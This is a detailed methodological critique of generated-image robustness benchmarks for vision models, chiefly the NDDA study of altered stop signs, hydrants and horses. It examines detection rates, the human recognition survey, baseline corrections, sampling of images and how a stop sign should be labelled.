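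Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, steer a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong. To avoid ambiguous ImageNet labels such as "drake" and "black widow", for which Stable Diffusion may draw something else, they generated an image for each label and checked it with ResNet-50, which was also the model they attacked. They dropped the label if ResNet-50 misclassified the image. This cut 1,000 labels to 466 and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images from 40% to 72%. The rise does not show that the remaining labels are more valid, because the filter would also drop a label with a correct image if ResNet-50 was bad at recognising that class.

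It makes sense for an attack to start from images that the classifier gets right, because otherwise the error cannot be attributed to the attack. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes the same step, but adds a majority vote by people to discard generated images that do not show the intended class, and a second vote after the attack. The classifier is used only to select the starting images, and people decide whether images are valid. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues got invalid images from two rival methods in nearly half of cases, and they concede that a fair comparison is impossible unless people remove the corrupted ones.

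In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) also start from images that a model handles correctly, then use a diffusion model to change one feature, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. One of their rules is that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. They assume that the edit keeps the vehicle within that distance and in that lane. If an edit also moved the vehicle beyond 10 metres, the rule would no longer apply, and accelerating might be correct.

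Some steps in CNS-Bench are also circular. For the labelled sample, Dünkel and colleagues dropped every series whose unshifted image was misclassified or matched its class name poorly. If DINOv2 and at least one of three other classifiers recognised an image, and the text match was good enough, they counted the image as "easy" and accepted it without asking people. This saved a lot of labour, and few out-of-class images seem likely to pass all of those checks.

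The choice of filter models is more worrying, because CLIP and DINOv2 are also among the classifiers tested. Dünkel and colleagues deliberately avoided filter models trained on ImageNet, but the ten lowest relative errors all belong to the CLIP and DINOv2 families. The filter removes images whose CLIP or DINOv2 features have moved too far from the original, so the remaining images are ones on which these models are fairly stable. This can't fully explain their low errors, since both families learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, and their smaller members did not do especially well. A check with human labels, or with a filter built from unrelated models, could show how much the filter contributes.

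### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Dünkel and colleagues compared their images with real weather using *OOD-CV*, a collection of photographs of ten object categories, sorted by nuisance. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training photographs and tested it on real and generated weather. On the generated images, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to s = 1.5 and began to drop at s = 2, most of all in fog. Accuracy on the real photographs was much lower, at 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog, though the fog figure comes from only 24 photographs.

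Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise, low image quality and objects cut off by the frame. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that generated objects are simply easier to recognise. A training experiment gives better evidence that the generated shifts have something in common with real ones. Further training on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and CNS-Bench images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%, although its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by two percentage points.

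They also warn that a failure is not always due to the intended nuisance. The generator learned from pictures in which snow appears alongside other things, so an adapter for "husky in heavy snow" might add a sledge as well. Keeping the layout fixed reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A newer generator would not necessarily close the gap. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared 13 generators and found that images from newer ones were generally less useful for training. On photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 was 73.0% accurate when trained on other real photographs, 45.5% when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022), and 9.9% when trained on images from Qwen-Image (released in 2025). The decline also appeared when they trained object detectors. With only a class name as the prompt, newer models tend to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures,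 often with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. Detailed captions restored some of the variety but did little to fix the unrealistic fine texture.

These images could still make a valid test. A classifier trained on a hundred nearly identical pictures of foxes never learns what other foxes look like, but each picture can show whether adding snow causes an error. Newer generators also follow prompts better, which should mean fewer out-of-class images. The reverse experiment matters more for testing. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on generated images, and accuracy tended to be higher on images from newer generators. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, likewise scored up to 96.86% on images from modern generators. A high score on generated images may therefore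 reflect the generator more than the classifier, and a narrow range of pictures will miss failures that depend on an unusual pose or a cluttered background.

Generated images may be enough for choosing a model if they rank the candidates correctly. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this on drone imagery. Four models for finding debris on roads all scored lower on generated images than on real ones, but their order was the same, and the best model stayed first however the images were resampled. Four detectors for vehicles and pedestrians all scored higher on the generated images, but their order changed, and Faster R-CNN fell from first on the real photographs to last. The real scores were only about two points apart, so the original order may not be very reliable, and the generated scenes were not matched to the real ones. Still, the result shows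 that using the same class labels does not guarantee that the same model will rank first on generated and real images.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) is more favourable to generated data. It analyses theoretically how such data can improve an estimate of a model's error when the real test set is small and fixed. The generated examples supplement the real ones, which remain available as a check.

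## Do detectors still report an object when the prompt removes its defining features?

Detectors often still report the object, but the rate varies widely with the object, the image generator and the detector. The main evidence comes from NDDA (Natural Denoising Diffusion Attack), a dataset that Sato and colleagues built from prompts such as "blue stop sign", which name an object but ask for something it should not have. Unlike ImageNet-D and CNS-Bench, NDDA tests whether detectors report objects that are not there, so a high detection rate on its altered images is bad, provided people agree that the object is gone.

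### Prompts that keep the name and change the object

Earlier research on human vision identified shape, colour and texture as the features people rely on most. Sato and colleagues split texture into text and pattern, since people may not accept a sign as a stop sign unless it says "STOP". A prompt can alter or keep each of the four features, which gives 16 combinations. The team generated 50 images per combination with each of three diffusion models: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF.

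The main experiments cover stop signs, fire hydrants and horses, which are all classes in COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs that developers often use to train detectors. The full release contains 45,820 images in 15 classes from seven generators. Each image is stored in a folder named after its prompt, so the label records what Sato and colleagues requested, whether or not the generator drew it.

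They ran five detectors trained on COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, and calculated one rate for each set of images:

detection rate = images with at least one reported stop sign / all images in the set.

The benign set comes from the plain prompt. The table gives the average rate over the five detectors, with the rate for one of them, YOLOv5, in parentheses.

| Altered feature | Example prompt | DeepFloyd IF | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
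|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign) | stop sign | 98% (88%) | 95% (76%) | 74% (50%) |
| Shape | square stop sign | 66% (52%) | 86% (36%) | 37% (24%) |
| Colour | blue stop sign | 88% (58%) | 87% (48%) | 67% (40%) |
| Text | stop sign with "hello" on it | 88% (78%) | 82% (32%) | 68% (56%) |
| Pattern | stop sign with a checkerboard pattern paint on it | 82% (64%) | 51% (10%) | 68% (48%) |
| All four | blue square stop sign with "hello" and checkerboard paint on it | 32% (0%) | 6% (0%) | 28% (6%) |

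Altering one feature usually left most detections unchanged. Altering all four removed most of them, though about three in ten of the DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 2 images were still detected as stop signs. Shape was the most important single feature for those two generators, and pattern was the most important for DALL-E 2.

The detectors behind these averages differed widely. On DeepFloyd IF's fully altered images, YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 60%, YOLOv5 in none, and the other three in 32% to 34%. A rate of 34% is 17 images out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 48%. Averaging over five detectors reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem to, because all five ran on the same 50 images.

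YOLOv5 looks more robust than the others, but it also reported fewer of the ordinary stop signs, including only half of Stable Diffusion 2's. A detector that reports fewer objects makes fewer false-object errors regardless of what it has learned. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because YOLOv5's reporting rate fell from 76% to 10% when DALL-E 2 added a pattern, while the average of the other four fell only from 100% to 61%.

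Sato and colleagues say that each detector in the table averages at least 37%, and that this share of the images could serve as attacks. But these averages include the benign set, where reporting a stop sign is correct, and YOLOv5's average on DALL-E 2 is printed as 34%. Over the five attacked sets, YOLOv5 averages 25% for DALL-E 2, 35% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 50% for DeepFloyd IF. Their headline figure of 32% for fully altered stop signs also comes from DeepFloyd IF, while the mean over the three generators is 22%.

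### Hydrants and horses

For the other two classes, Sato and colleagues altered shape, colour and pattern. These are again averages over the five detectors:

| Class and generator | Benign | Shape | Colour | Pattern | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant, DeepFloyd IF | 96% | 52% | 88% | 88% | 47% |
| Hydrant, DALL-E 2 | 86% | 14% | 86% | 65% | 4% |
| Hydrant, Stable Diffusion 2 | 82% | 12% | 94% | 94% | 3% |
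| Horse, DeepFloyd IF | 88% | 90% | 68% | 52% | 26% |
| Horse, DALL-E 2 | 74% | 86% | 34% | 13% | 9% |
| Horse, Stable Diffusion 2 | 84% | 98% | 59% | 50% | 53% |

Shape matters most for hydrants. But for horses, the detection rate rises with all three generators when the prompt alters the shape. With DALL-E 2, it rises from 74% to 86%, and all five detectors report more horses.

The prompt template puts a shape word before the subject, so the prompt for a horse is something like "square horse". It is unclear what a square horse should look like, and the generators probably drew ordinary horses. Part of the rise could also be chance, since each set has only 50 images. The 86% is not evidence that detectors ignore a horse's shape, because nothing shows that the shape changed in the images.

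The apparent rise in detection, from 82% for plain Stable Diffusion 2 hydrants to 94% for recoloured ones, comes from one detector, RTMDet. Its printed rate is 20% on the plain hydrants and 100% on the recoloured ones, while the other four detectors found nearly all of both. The 20% may well be a misprint.

Sato and colleagues chose these three classes because detectors had found them in generated images relatively often in preliminary tests. The choice is reasonable, since a detection rate that starts low has little room to fall, but the resulting rates don't represent objects in general. For all 15 classes, they report that the median detection rate stays above zero after every feature has been altered, though even a very low rate would meet that standard.

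### Separate samples and disobeyed prompts

The generator produced a separate set of 50 images for each prompt, rather than recoloring the same stop signs blue, so the sets can also differ in the size of the sign, the angle, the background and the number of signs in view. Any of these could cause a ten-point difference between two sets.

A more serious problem is that the generator may not do what the prompt says. Let q be the share of attacked images in which the feature is really gone, r the detection rate on those images, and r₀ the rate on images where the feature survived. Then

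measured rate = q·r + (1 − q)·r₀.

For DeepFloyd IF's altered text, the measured detection rate is 88%. The rate for images that still show "STOP", r₀, should be near the benign rate of 98%. The rate for images without the word, r, then depends on how many images lost it. If all of them did, r is 88%. If half did, r is 78%, and if a fifth did, 48%. If only a tenth did, r is about zero, and the detectors made almost no false-object errors.

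Here, some evidence about q comes from a possible defence that Sato and colleagues tested. They used text-reading software to flag images without the word "stop". It flagged 92% of DeepFloyd IF's altered-text images and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary ones. The software can misread lettering, but q is probably around 0.9, which puts r at about 87%, so this objection makes little difference to the 88% figure.

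DeepFloyd IF was the best of the generators at drawing requested words, so the others may have followed the text prompts less often. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that Stable Diffusion 2.1 frequently left "STOP" on the sign when given NDDA-style prompts. They sorted new images by whether the word was there, then pasted them at random sizes and angles into street and other photographs without stop signs. Averaged over eight detectors, the detection rate was 45.8% with the word and 15.3% without it. The rate was higher with the word for all eight, including the fairly recent YOLOv11 (44.4% against 11.9%).

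That gap is much larger than the ten points that DeepFloyd IF's images lost when their text changed. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues' prompts also altered other features, which left the lettering as one of the few cues. They were also comparing NDDA with a new attack of their own, although two of them had also worked on NDDA. In any case, when a set mixes signs with and without "STOP", the signs that still have it can account for a good part of the detection rate.

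A prompt can also change features it doesn't mention. When prompts altered a feature other than the text, the text-reading software still flagged 40% or more of the images, at least ten times the rate for ordinary signs. The altered signs should have kept their lettering, so changing one feature seems often to have damaged another. Even with the plain prompt "stop sign", Google Duet, one of the other generators, drew pictures that did not look like stop signs.

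Sato and colleagues acknowledge that a generator might draw a normal stop sign despite the prompt. They considered checking every image by hand too expensive, so they ran a user study on a small selection instead.

### Classifiers have to name something

Sato and colleagues also trained four classifiers on objects cut out of COCO photographs, with 500 pictures per class. The classifiers still labeled fully altered stop signs as "stop sign" in 47% of Stable Diffusion 2's images, 51% of DALL-E 2's and 78% of DeepFloyd IF's. These rates are higher than the detectors' rates on the same pictures but are weaker evidence of a false-object error.

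A classifier has to pick one of its classes even if none of them fits. COCO has 80 classes, and "stop sign" is the only road sign among them. For a blue square board with "hello" on it, the alternatives include "parking meter" and "traffic light", so "stop sign" is arguably the best answer available. A detector can report nothing. Its training photographs also contain many other signs without a label, from which it has presumably learned that most signs are not stop signs. The classifiers, by contrast, were trained only on cut-out objects from the 80 classes.

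The results fit this explanation. On DALL-E 2's fully altered images, the classifiers' rate is 51% for stop signs and 60% for hydrants, while the detectors' rate is 6% and 4%. The gap is smaller for DALL-E 2's horses, at 16% for classifiers and 9% for detectors, and there is no gap for Stable Diffusion 2's horses, where both rates are 53%. COCO includes several other animals, such as zebras, cows and dogs, so a classifier can assign another animal label when a picture is not quite a horse.

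Beating a random guess, which would be right about one time in 80, is therefore not enough. The classifiers' 47% would mean more if we could compare it with the share of *other* signs that they label "stop sign", or if they had a "none of these" class trained on such signs.

The same problem affects a comparison by Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks*. They generated 160 altered versions of four German road signs and filtered them by hand so that none looked like a real sign. Two chatbots, GPT-4V and Google's Bard, correctly rejected 84% and 85% of the images, while ResNeXt, a classifier trained only on road signs, was right on 17%. However, ResNeXt was bound to score low because Aldeen and colleagues had kept only images that it labelled as a road sign with over 80% confidence. The chatbots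 could also answer "no", and they were given a strong hint, because they were asked whether the sign had the same shape, colour, pattern and text as a real one. On genuine signs, GPT-4V was right only 79% of the time, compared with 99.5% for ResNeXt.

### Newer detectors and street scenes

Sato and colleagues found that the newer YOLOv8 generally reported more of the altered stop signs than YOLOv5 did, especially in DALL-E 2's images, so newer detectors are not reliably better at rejecting them.

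Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, reused the released NDDA stop signs, apparently those from Stable Diffusion 2. They pasted them at random positions into six photographs taken from cars and kept the threshold at 0.5. Averaging their results over the six scenes gives these detection rates:

| Altered feature | YOLOv5 | RT-DETR | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 16% | 26% | 9% |
| Colour | 10% | 45% | 9% |
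| Text | 42% | 62% | 28% |
| Pattern | 44% | 60% | 27% |
| All four | 5% | 14% | 3% |

YOLOv10 reports the fewest, but RT-DETR, which is also newer than YOLOv5, reports the most. As with YOLOv5 in the original test, it would help to know how many real stop signs each detector finds under the same conditions. Xing and colleagues give no results for plain generated stop signs in these scenes, so a low count in the table could reflect either robustness to altered features or a general tendency to miss small signs.

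The rates also depend on the threshold. In one scene, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the average rate from 44% to 29% for altered text and from 19% to 6% for altered shape.

Xing and colleagues also compared detection of the same image, at the same size and position, on a black background and in a street scene. The detection rate was generally lower in the scene. The detector reported one image as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one street and missed it in another. The pasted image was identical each time, so the surroundings must have caused the difference. This comparison is better controlled than NDDA's comparison of benign and attacked sets, but it tests the effect of the background, not the sign's features.

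In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) generated 50 images for each of 15 altered stop-sign prompts and simulated views from 180 angles. Detector confidence was usually highest from straight ahead and tended to fall as the prompts altered more features. Prompts that altered the same number of features gave very different results, and only a minority worked well. The main NDDA tables use one prompt per feature, so they are weak evidence of how much "colour" or "shape" matters.

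### Edited pairs and a missing control

A stronger test would start with an accepted picture of a stop sign and change only its colour, leaving the rest of the scene alone. CNS-Bench comes close to this when it adds snow while keeping the layout fixed. With N such pairs,

change in detection rate = (detections gained − detections lost) / N.

Suppose a detector reports a horse in 37 of 50 pictures before an edit and in 43 after it, the same rates as for DALL-E 2's horses. It may have gained six horses and lost none, or gained 13 and lost seven. The overall rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the edit changed the result for 20 pictures.

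Someone also has to check that the edit worked. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues inspected every image by hand to confirm that the intended feature was gone and the others were unaffected. Detection rates were 62% without the normal shape, 69% without the colour, 71% without the pattern, 82% without the text and 54% without any of them. The check is a good model for later work, but the rates don't transfer to NDDA because there were only three images per type of prompt, and Ma and colleagues had optimised them to trigger a detector.

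The comparison would also need control images generated from prompts that don't mention stop signs, which Sato and colleagues do not report. They propose that when the prompt names an object, diffusion models add features that people can't see but detectors respond to. To test this, the same detectors could be run on images of a "blue square sign with 'hello' on it and checkerboard paint on it", generated without the word "stop". If they reported stop signs in 5% of those images, compared with 32% when the prompt included the name, then the name would be contributing to the detections. If they reported them in 30%, the detectors would be too prone to label roadside signs as stop signs. That would still be a fault in a car, but a different one, and photographs of ordinary shop signs could reveal it just as well.

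## Did people fail to see the objects that the detectors reported?

People mostly failed to see the altered stop signs that detectors reported. In the NDDA user study, people said there was a stop sign in only 7% of their answers about signs with altered text, while detectors reported one in 88% of such images on average. But people also answered "no" for many ordinary stop signs, including real ones, so the 7% can't be attributed entirely to the altered text.

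### What the participants saw and answered

After an ethics review, Sato and colleagues recruited 82 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. They collected no other personal information, so it is unknown how many participants drove. Participants answered yes or no to whether each image contained the object of interest, such as a stop sign or a fire hydrant.

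Participants first saw three real photographs as a baseline, then images from DeepFloyd IF, and then images from BigSleep, which uses CLIP to guide a GAN, an older kind of generator. Sato and colleagues used only these two generators so that participants could keep concentrating. For each prompt, they showed three images in which at least one detector had reported the object.

The stop-sign results for DeepFloyd IF are below, next to the average detection rates on its full sets of 50 images:

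| Stop-sign images | Human recognition rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 65% | not reported |
| Plain prompt | 56% | 98% |
| Shape altered | 19% | 66% |
| Colour altered | 11% | 88% |
| Text altered | 7% | 88% |
| Pattern altered | 25% | 82% |
| All four altered | 8% | 32% |

The paper's headline result, an 88% detection rate with signs that 93% of people failed to recognise, comes from the altered-text row. The 93% is probably a share of answers rather than of people. If all 82 participants judged all three images, the 7% of answers that recognised a sign comes to about 17. Those answers could have come from 17 different people, so about a fifth of the participants may have recognised at least one of the signs.

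Sato and colleagues report that recognition of hydrants and horses was also much lower after the alterations, but the feature that mattered most varied with the object. An attack also cannot succeed more often than the detectors report the object, which limits success on DeepFloyd IF's fully altered images to 47% for hydrants and 26% for horses.

People recognised the target in at most 4% of answers about BigSleep's images, which Sato and colleagues call far from realistic. The study's definition makes these images stealthy to at least 96% of people. A generator can score very well on stealth by failing to draw the object, but its images are only useful as attacks if detectors still report that object. The detectors reported a stop sign in 7.5% of BigSleep's fully altered images.

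### Correcting for the baseline

Participants answered "no" 35% of the time when asked whether a real photograph of a stop sign contained one, and 44% of the time for signs generated from the plain prompt. In the headline, every "no" counts as a result of the alteration, although many participants evidently said "no" for other reasons.

The fairest comparison is therefore between 56% for the plain prompt and 7% for altered text, which is still a large drop of 49 percentage points. Both sets of images came from the same generator and appeared in the same part of the survey, so people's reactions to the look of generated images should affect both.

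The low baseline may reflect how participants understood the task. Sato and colleagues list the survey form in their references as "AI Images' Realism Survey". Participants who saw that title may have judged whether the picture looked real instead of whether it showed a stop sign. Ma and colleagues give the survey's core question as "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" Someone who recognised a stop sign but could tell it was computer-generated might reasonably answer "no".

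This explanation is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people the same question, 90% of the answers for ordinary signs were "yes". The word "real" alone probably doesn't explain a baseline of 56% or 65%, though the title could have added to its effect. Participants may also have answered carelessly, and Sato and colleagues describe no attention checks like those used for ImageNet-D. One unclear photograph could also have lowered the rate for real signs considerably.

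A simple model gives a rough correction. Suppose a share g of answers is "no" regardless of the alteration, and t is the recognition rate among the rest. Then the measured rate is

h = (1 − g) · t.

If everybody else recognises the plain signs, 1 − g is 56%. For altered text, t is then 7/56, or 12.5%, so the corrected stealth figure is 87.5% instead of 93%. For altered pattern, stealth falls from 75% to 55%. The model assumes that g is the same for every prompt, but if participants were judging realism, g was probably higher for the stranger signs. The corrected stealth figures for those signs would then still be too high.

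### How often did both happen on the same image?

An attack succeeds only if a detector reports a stop sign in an image where people do not see one. The 88% detection rate comes from testing five detectors on 50 images, while the 93% of people who saw no stop sign were looking at three images. Sato and colleagues do not report how often both happened with the same image, so their study does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

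It is possible to calculate limits by assuming that both rates hold for the same population of images. If d is the detection rate and s = 1 − h is the share of "no" answers, then joint success J satisfies

max(0, d + s − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(d, s).

For altered text, the detectors miss 12% and people recognise 7%. Either one makes the attack fail, so it succeeds 81% of the time if these failures never overlap and 88% if they overlap completely. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the corrected stealth figures.

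| Stop-sign images | Joint success, as measured | Joint success, baseline corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42–44% | 0% |
| Shape altered | 47–66% | 32–66% |
| Colour altered | 77–88% | 68–80% |
| Text altered | 81–88% | 76–88% |
| Pattern altered | 57–75% | 37–55% |
| All four altered | 24–32% | 18–32% |

Without the correction, unaltered "stop sign" images would count as successful attacks 42–44% of the time. That is higher than the 24–32% for fully altered signs, because detectors report nearly all of the unaltered ones. The correction sets the rate for the plain prompt to zero by design. Altered text and altered colour still have high rates after the correction, so the low baseline doesn't overturn the main finding for those two features.

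The true values probably lie towards the lower ends of these ranges, because people and detectors both respond to the word "STOP". In Ma and colleagues' tests of NDDA-style images, people recognised 68% of the signs that kept the word and 26% of those that lost it, and the detection rate was also higher with the word. If detectors also report most of the signs that people recognise, fewer of the reported signs are ones that people miss, so joint success is lower.

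The assumption of a single population is safer for some prompts than for others, because participants saw only images that had fooled at least one detector. This selection hardly matters for altered text. Faster R-CNN alone reported a stop sign in 96% of that set, so at most two of the 50 images could have been excluded. For fully altered signs, the highest rate for any detector was YOLOv3's 60%, so up to 40% of the set could have been excluded. If the full 40% were excluded, the average detection rate among the remaining images would be about 53% instead of 32%, and joint success on the kind of image people saw could be well above the range in the table.

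### Why more participants would not have helped much

Some altered signs are easier to recognise than others, so the recognition rate depends on which images the researchers show as well as on whom they ask. With K images and N people who each judge all of them, the uncertainty in the average is roughly

variance = σ²_image / K + σ²_person / N + σ²_rest / (K · N).

The σ² terms stand for differences between images, differences between people, and everything else. Recruiting more people shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. If recognition rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across images, the average over three images has a standard error of about 12 points, even with a million participants. With 50 images, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

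Psychologists have studied this problem in general. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically does not approach 100% as the number of people grows. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that most researchers would question a brain-imaging study that compared five very different people with five others, but many accept equally small samples of stimuli. It also warns that showing everyone the stimuli in the same order confounds the effects of order and stimulus. The NDDA survey did this at least partly, because it always showed the real photographs first and BigSleep's images last.

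Three images are especially weak evidence about exceptions. Suppose 20% of the altered-text signs are still easy to recognise. Three images picked at random would include none of these about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the study would then report very low recognition. Even if everyone rejected all three images, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the recognisable share of the whole set would be 63%.

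A second set of images is therefore more informative than a second set of participants. Ma and colleagues also showed 100 people a second set, their hand-checked stop signs, again with three images per type of prompt.

| Altered feature | NDDA study | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 19% | 35% |
| Colour | 11% | 28% |
| Text | 7% | 19% |
| Pattern | 25% | 37% |
| All four | 8% | 16% |

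In both studies, text matters most to people, followed by colour, shape and pattern. Two unrelated rankings of four features would match one time in 24, so the agreement is decent evidence for this order, even though the differences within each study are small for samples of three images. The rates themselves are much less certain. Ma and colleagues' rates are all higher than those in NDDA, and they report no baseline rate for ordinary signs in this experiment.

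Their two experiments also gave different results. People recognised 68% of the altered NDDA-style signs that still said "STOP", but only 28% to 37% of the hand-checked signs that had lost their shape, colour or pattern and should have kept the word. The second group came from a method that optimises images to trigger a detector, which may have made them look stranger. The word "STOP" does not guarantee recognition, and the choice of images can change the result by 30 percentage points or more.

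### Is a red octagon that reads "hello" a stop sign?

The altered-text signs have the highest joint success in NDDA, but their correct label is also the most open to dispute. Hardly anybody would call a blue square with "hello" on it a stop sign, but a red octagon with "hello" on it lacks only the word "stop". If the octagon still counts as a stop sign, a detector that reports one is correct, and most of the 88% is not error.

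The participants' answers support Sato and colleagues' view that the word "STOP" is especially important, at least for English speakers in the United States. Neither the English word nor the octagon is essential to stop signs in general, because the 1968 United Nations convention on road signs allows the national language instead of English, and also allows a round sign with a red triangle inside.

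One way to settle the label is to follow COCO, since a COCO test measures how well a detector reproduces that dataset's labels. This is consistent but gives little guidance here, because everyday photographs presumably contain very few red octagons that read "hello". COCO's labellers probably also marked stop signs that were partly hidden or covered in stickers, which would have encouraged the detectors to recognise stop signs without readable text.

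American sign regulations are much more specific. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2009) describes the standard stop sign as an octagon with a white border and "STOP" in white on red. The current edition, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), does not let road authorities replace the standard wording, so a sign that reads "hello" breaks the rules. But the manual also reserves the octagon for stop signs, and according to the manual, standard shapes and colours let road users recognise the type of sign promptly. A driver who sees a red octagon and prepares to stop before reading it is using the sign as intended.

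The law does not give a usable label for a picture, either. One American traffic ordinance, *Obedience to and Required Traffic-Control Devices; Presumption of Legality*, requires drivers to obey *official* signs. A perfect copy of a stop sign on a billboard is not official, and a generated image doesn't show who put the sign up. The ordinance also cannot be enforced if the sign is not "sufficiently legible to be seen by an ordinarily observant person", so the legal answer depends on human perception. FHWA likewise requires regulatory signs to be visible and legible enough to obtain compliance.

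The most useful standard for a car's detector is probably what a careful driver should do. Suppose a vandal paints "hello" over the word on a genuine stop sign at a junction. A driver who knows what red octagons mean should still stop, and a detector that missed the sign would make a dangerous missed-object error. If the same octagon appears in an advertisement beside a motorway, stopping would be dangerous, and reporting a stop sign would be a false-object error. The correct response depends on where the sign is, even though it looks the same in both places. The NDDA participants did not have to decide whether to stop, and their answers don't settle what a driver should do.

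The other classes in the study raise a similar problem. Fire hydrants come in many colours, so a blue one is normally still a hydrant, and a horse with a checkerboard painted on it is still a horse. Stop signs are the strongest case for NDDA because convention fixes their appearance.

### What labels for every image would cost and add

Sato and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people label every image. This is understandable for the full release of 45,820 images, which would need about 229,000 answers at five per image. At an assumed ten seconds per answer and the £9 an hour that Fazlija and colleagues paid their participants, those answers would cost about £5,700 before platform fees. But the main stop-sign results use only 900 images, 50 for each combination of six prompts and three generators. Labelling these on the same terms would take 12.5 hours and cost about £113.

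Sato and colleagues may already have collected enough answers to cover all 300 images behind DeepFloyd IF's detection rates. If all 82 participants judged all 18 of the model's stop-sign images, they gave 1,476 answers, which would have been almost five for each of the 300 images. Spreading the answers this way would have made the recognition rate for each image less precise, but the averages would have covered every image on which the detectors ran.

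With such labels, joint success no longer has to be bounded. It can be calculated as

J = (1/n) · Σᵢ dᵢ · (1 − hᵢ),

where dᵢ is the share of detectors that report a stop sign in image i, and hᵢ is the share of people who see one. Averages alone cannot provide this. Suppose a set has two images, and the detectors report a stop sign only in the first. If people also see a stop sign only in the first, joint success is zero. If they see one only in the second, it is 50%. The average detection and recognition rates are 50% in both cases.

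Labels would also help anyone who reuses the dataset. In their street-scene tests, Xing and colleagues counted every stop sign that a detector reported in an image from an altered prompt as an error. They don't describe checking whether people would still see a stop sign in each image. If every file had come with a recognition rate, they could have left out the signs on which the generator had ignored the prompt. They could also have separated the images in which almost no one sees a stop sign from those on which people disagree, perhaps including the red octagon that reads "hello".

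## What explains the detectors' response, and does it hold for printed signs?

Sato and colleagues think that detectors detect altered stop signs because text-to-image models put features into the pictures that people can't see. Their tests support this explanation only weakly, because the pictures may still contain visible cues, such as a pole or a white border. A Tesla also displayed 8 of 11 printed images as stop signs, but Sato and colleagues had picked those 11 because they seemed likely to succeed.

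### Features that models use and people don't

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that classifiers learn any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not it means anything to people. They define a feature φ as a function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of its redness. Let the label y be +1 for stop signs and −1 for everything else. A feature is useful if, on average over many images, it agrees with the label:

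E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most harmful change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps identify an object but does not survive tiny changes to the pixels. A faint texture might be non-robust even if nearly every photograph of a stop sign had it, while the sign's redness would survive such changes.

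To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 photographs very slightly, so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photographs with those classes. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled, with a dog called "ship", for example. A new classifier trained only on them was still right on 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

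This could explain why one generated picture triggers several detectors, since models trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features. But NDDA uses "robust" more narrowly, to mean only the shape, colour, text and pattern that the prompts alter. A signpost is not on that list, although anyone can see it and small pixel changes don't hide it. Removing the four listed features can therefore leave others that are robust in the usual sense.

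### Training a classifier on "robustified" pictures

Sato and colleagues tested their explanation with a method from Ilyas and colleagues for making training pictures that contain mostly robust features. The method needs an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one that has practised on deliberately altered images and is harder to fool. For each training picture x, it takes an unrelated picture and changes it until this classifier represents it internally in almost the same way as x:

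minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.

Here g is the internal representation and x_r is the new picture, which receives the label of x. Because the starting picture was unrelated to x, features the classifier ignores should no longer help predict the label.

Sato and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on robustified cut-outs from COCO and another on the original cut-outs. If detection depends on non-robust features, the first classifier should recognise fewer of the altered objects than the second. The table gives the share of images that each classifier assigned to the class in the prompt.

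| Images | Robustified, plain prompt | Robustified, fully altered | Normal, plain prompt | Normal, fully altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, DALL-E 2 | 100% | 34% | 100% | 70% |
| Stop sign, Stable Diffusion 2 | 78% | 58% | 80% | 66% |
| Stop sign, DeepFloyd IF | 100% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| **Stop sign, average** | 93% | 61% | 93% | 78% |
| Hydrant, DALL-E 2 | 66% | 10% | 94% | 36% |
| Hydrant, Stable Diffusion 2 | 96% | 42% | 96% | 38% |
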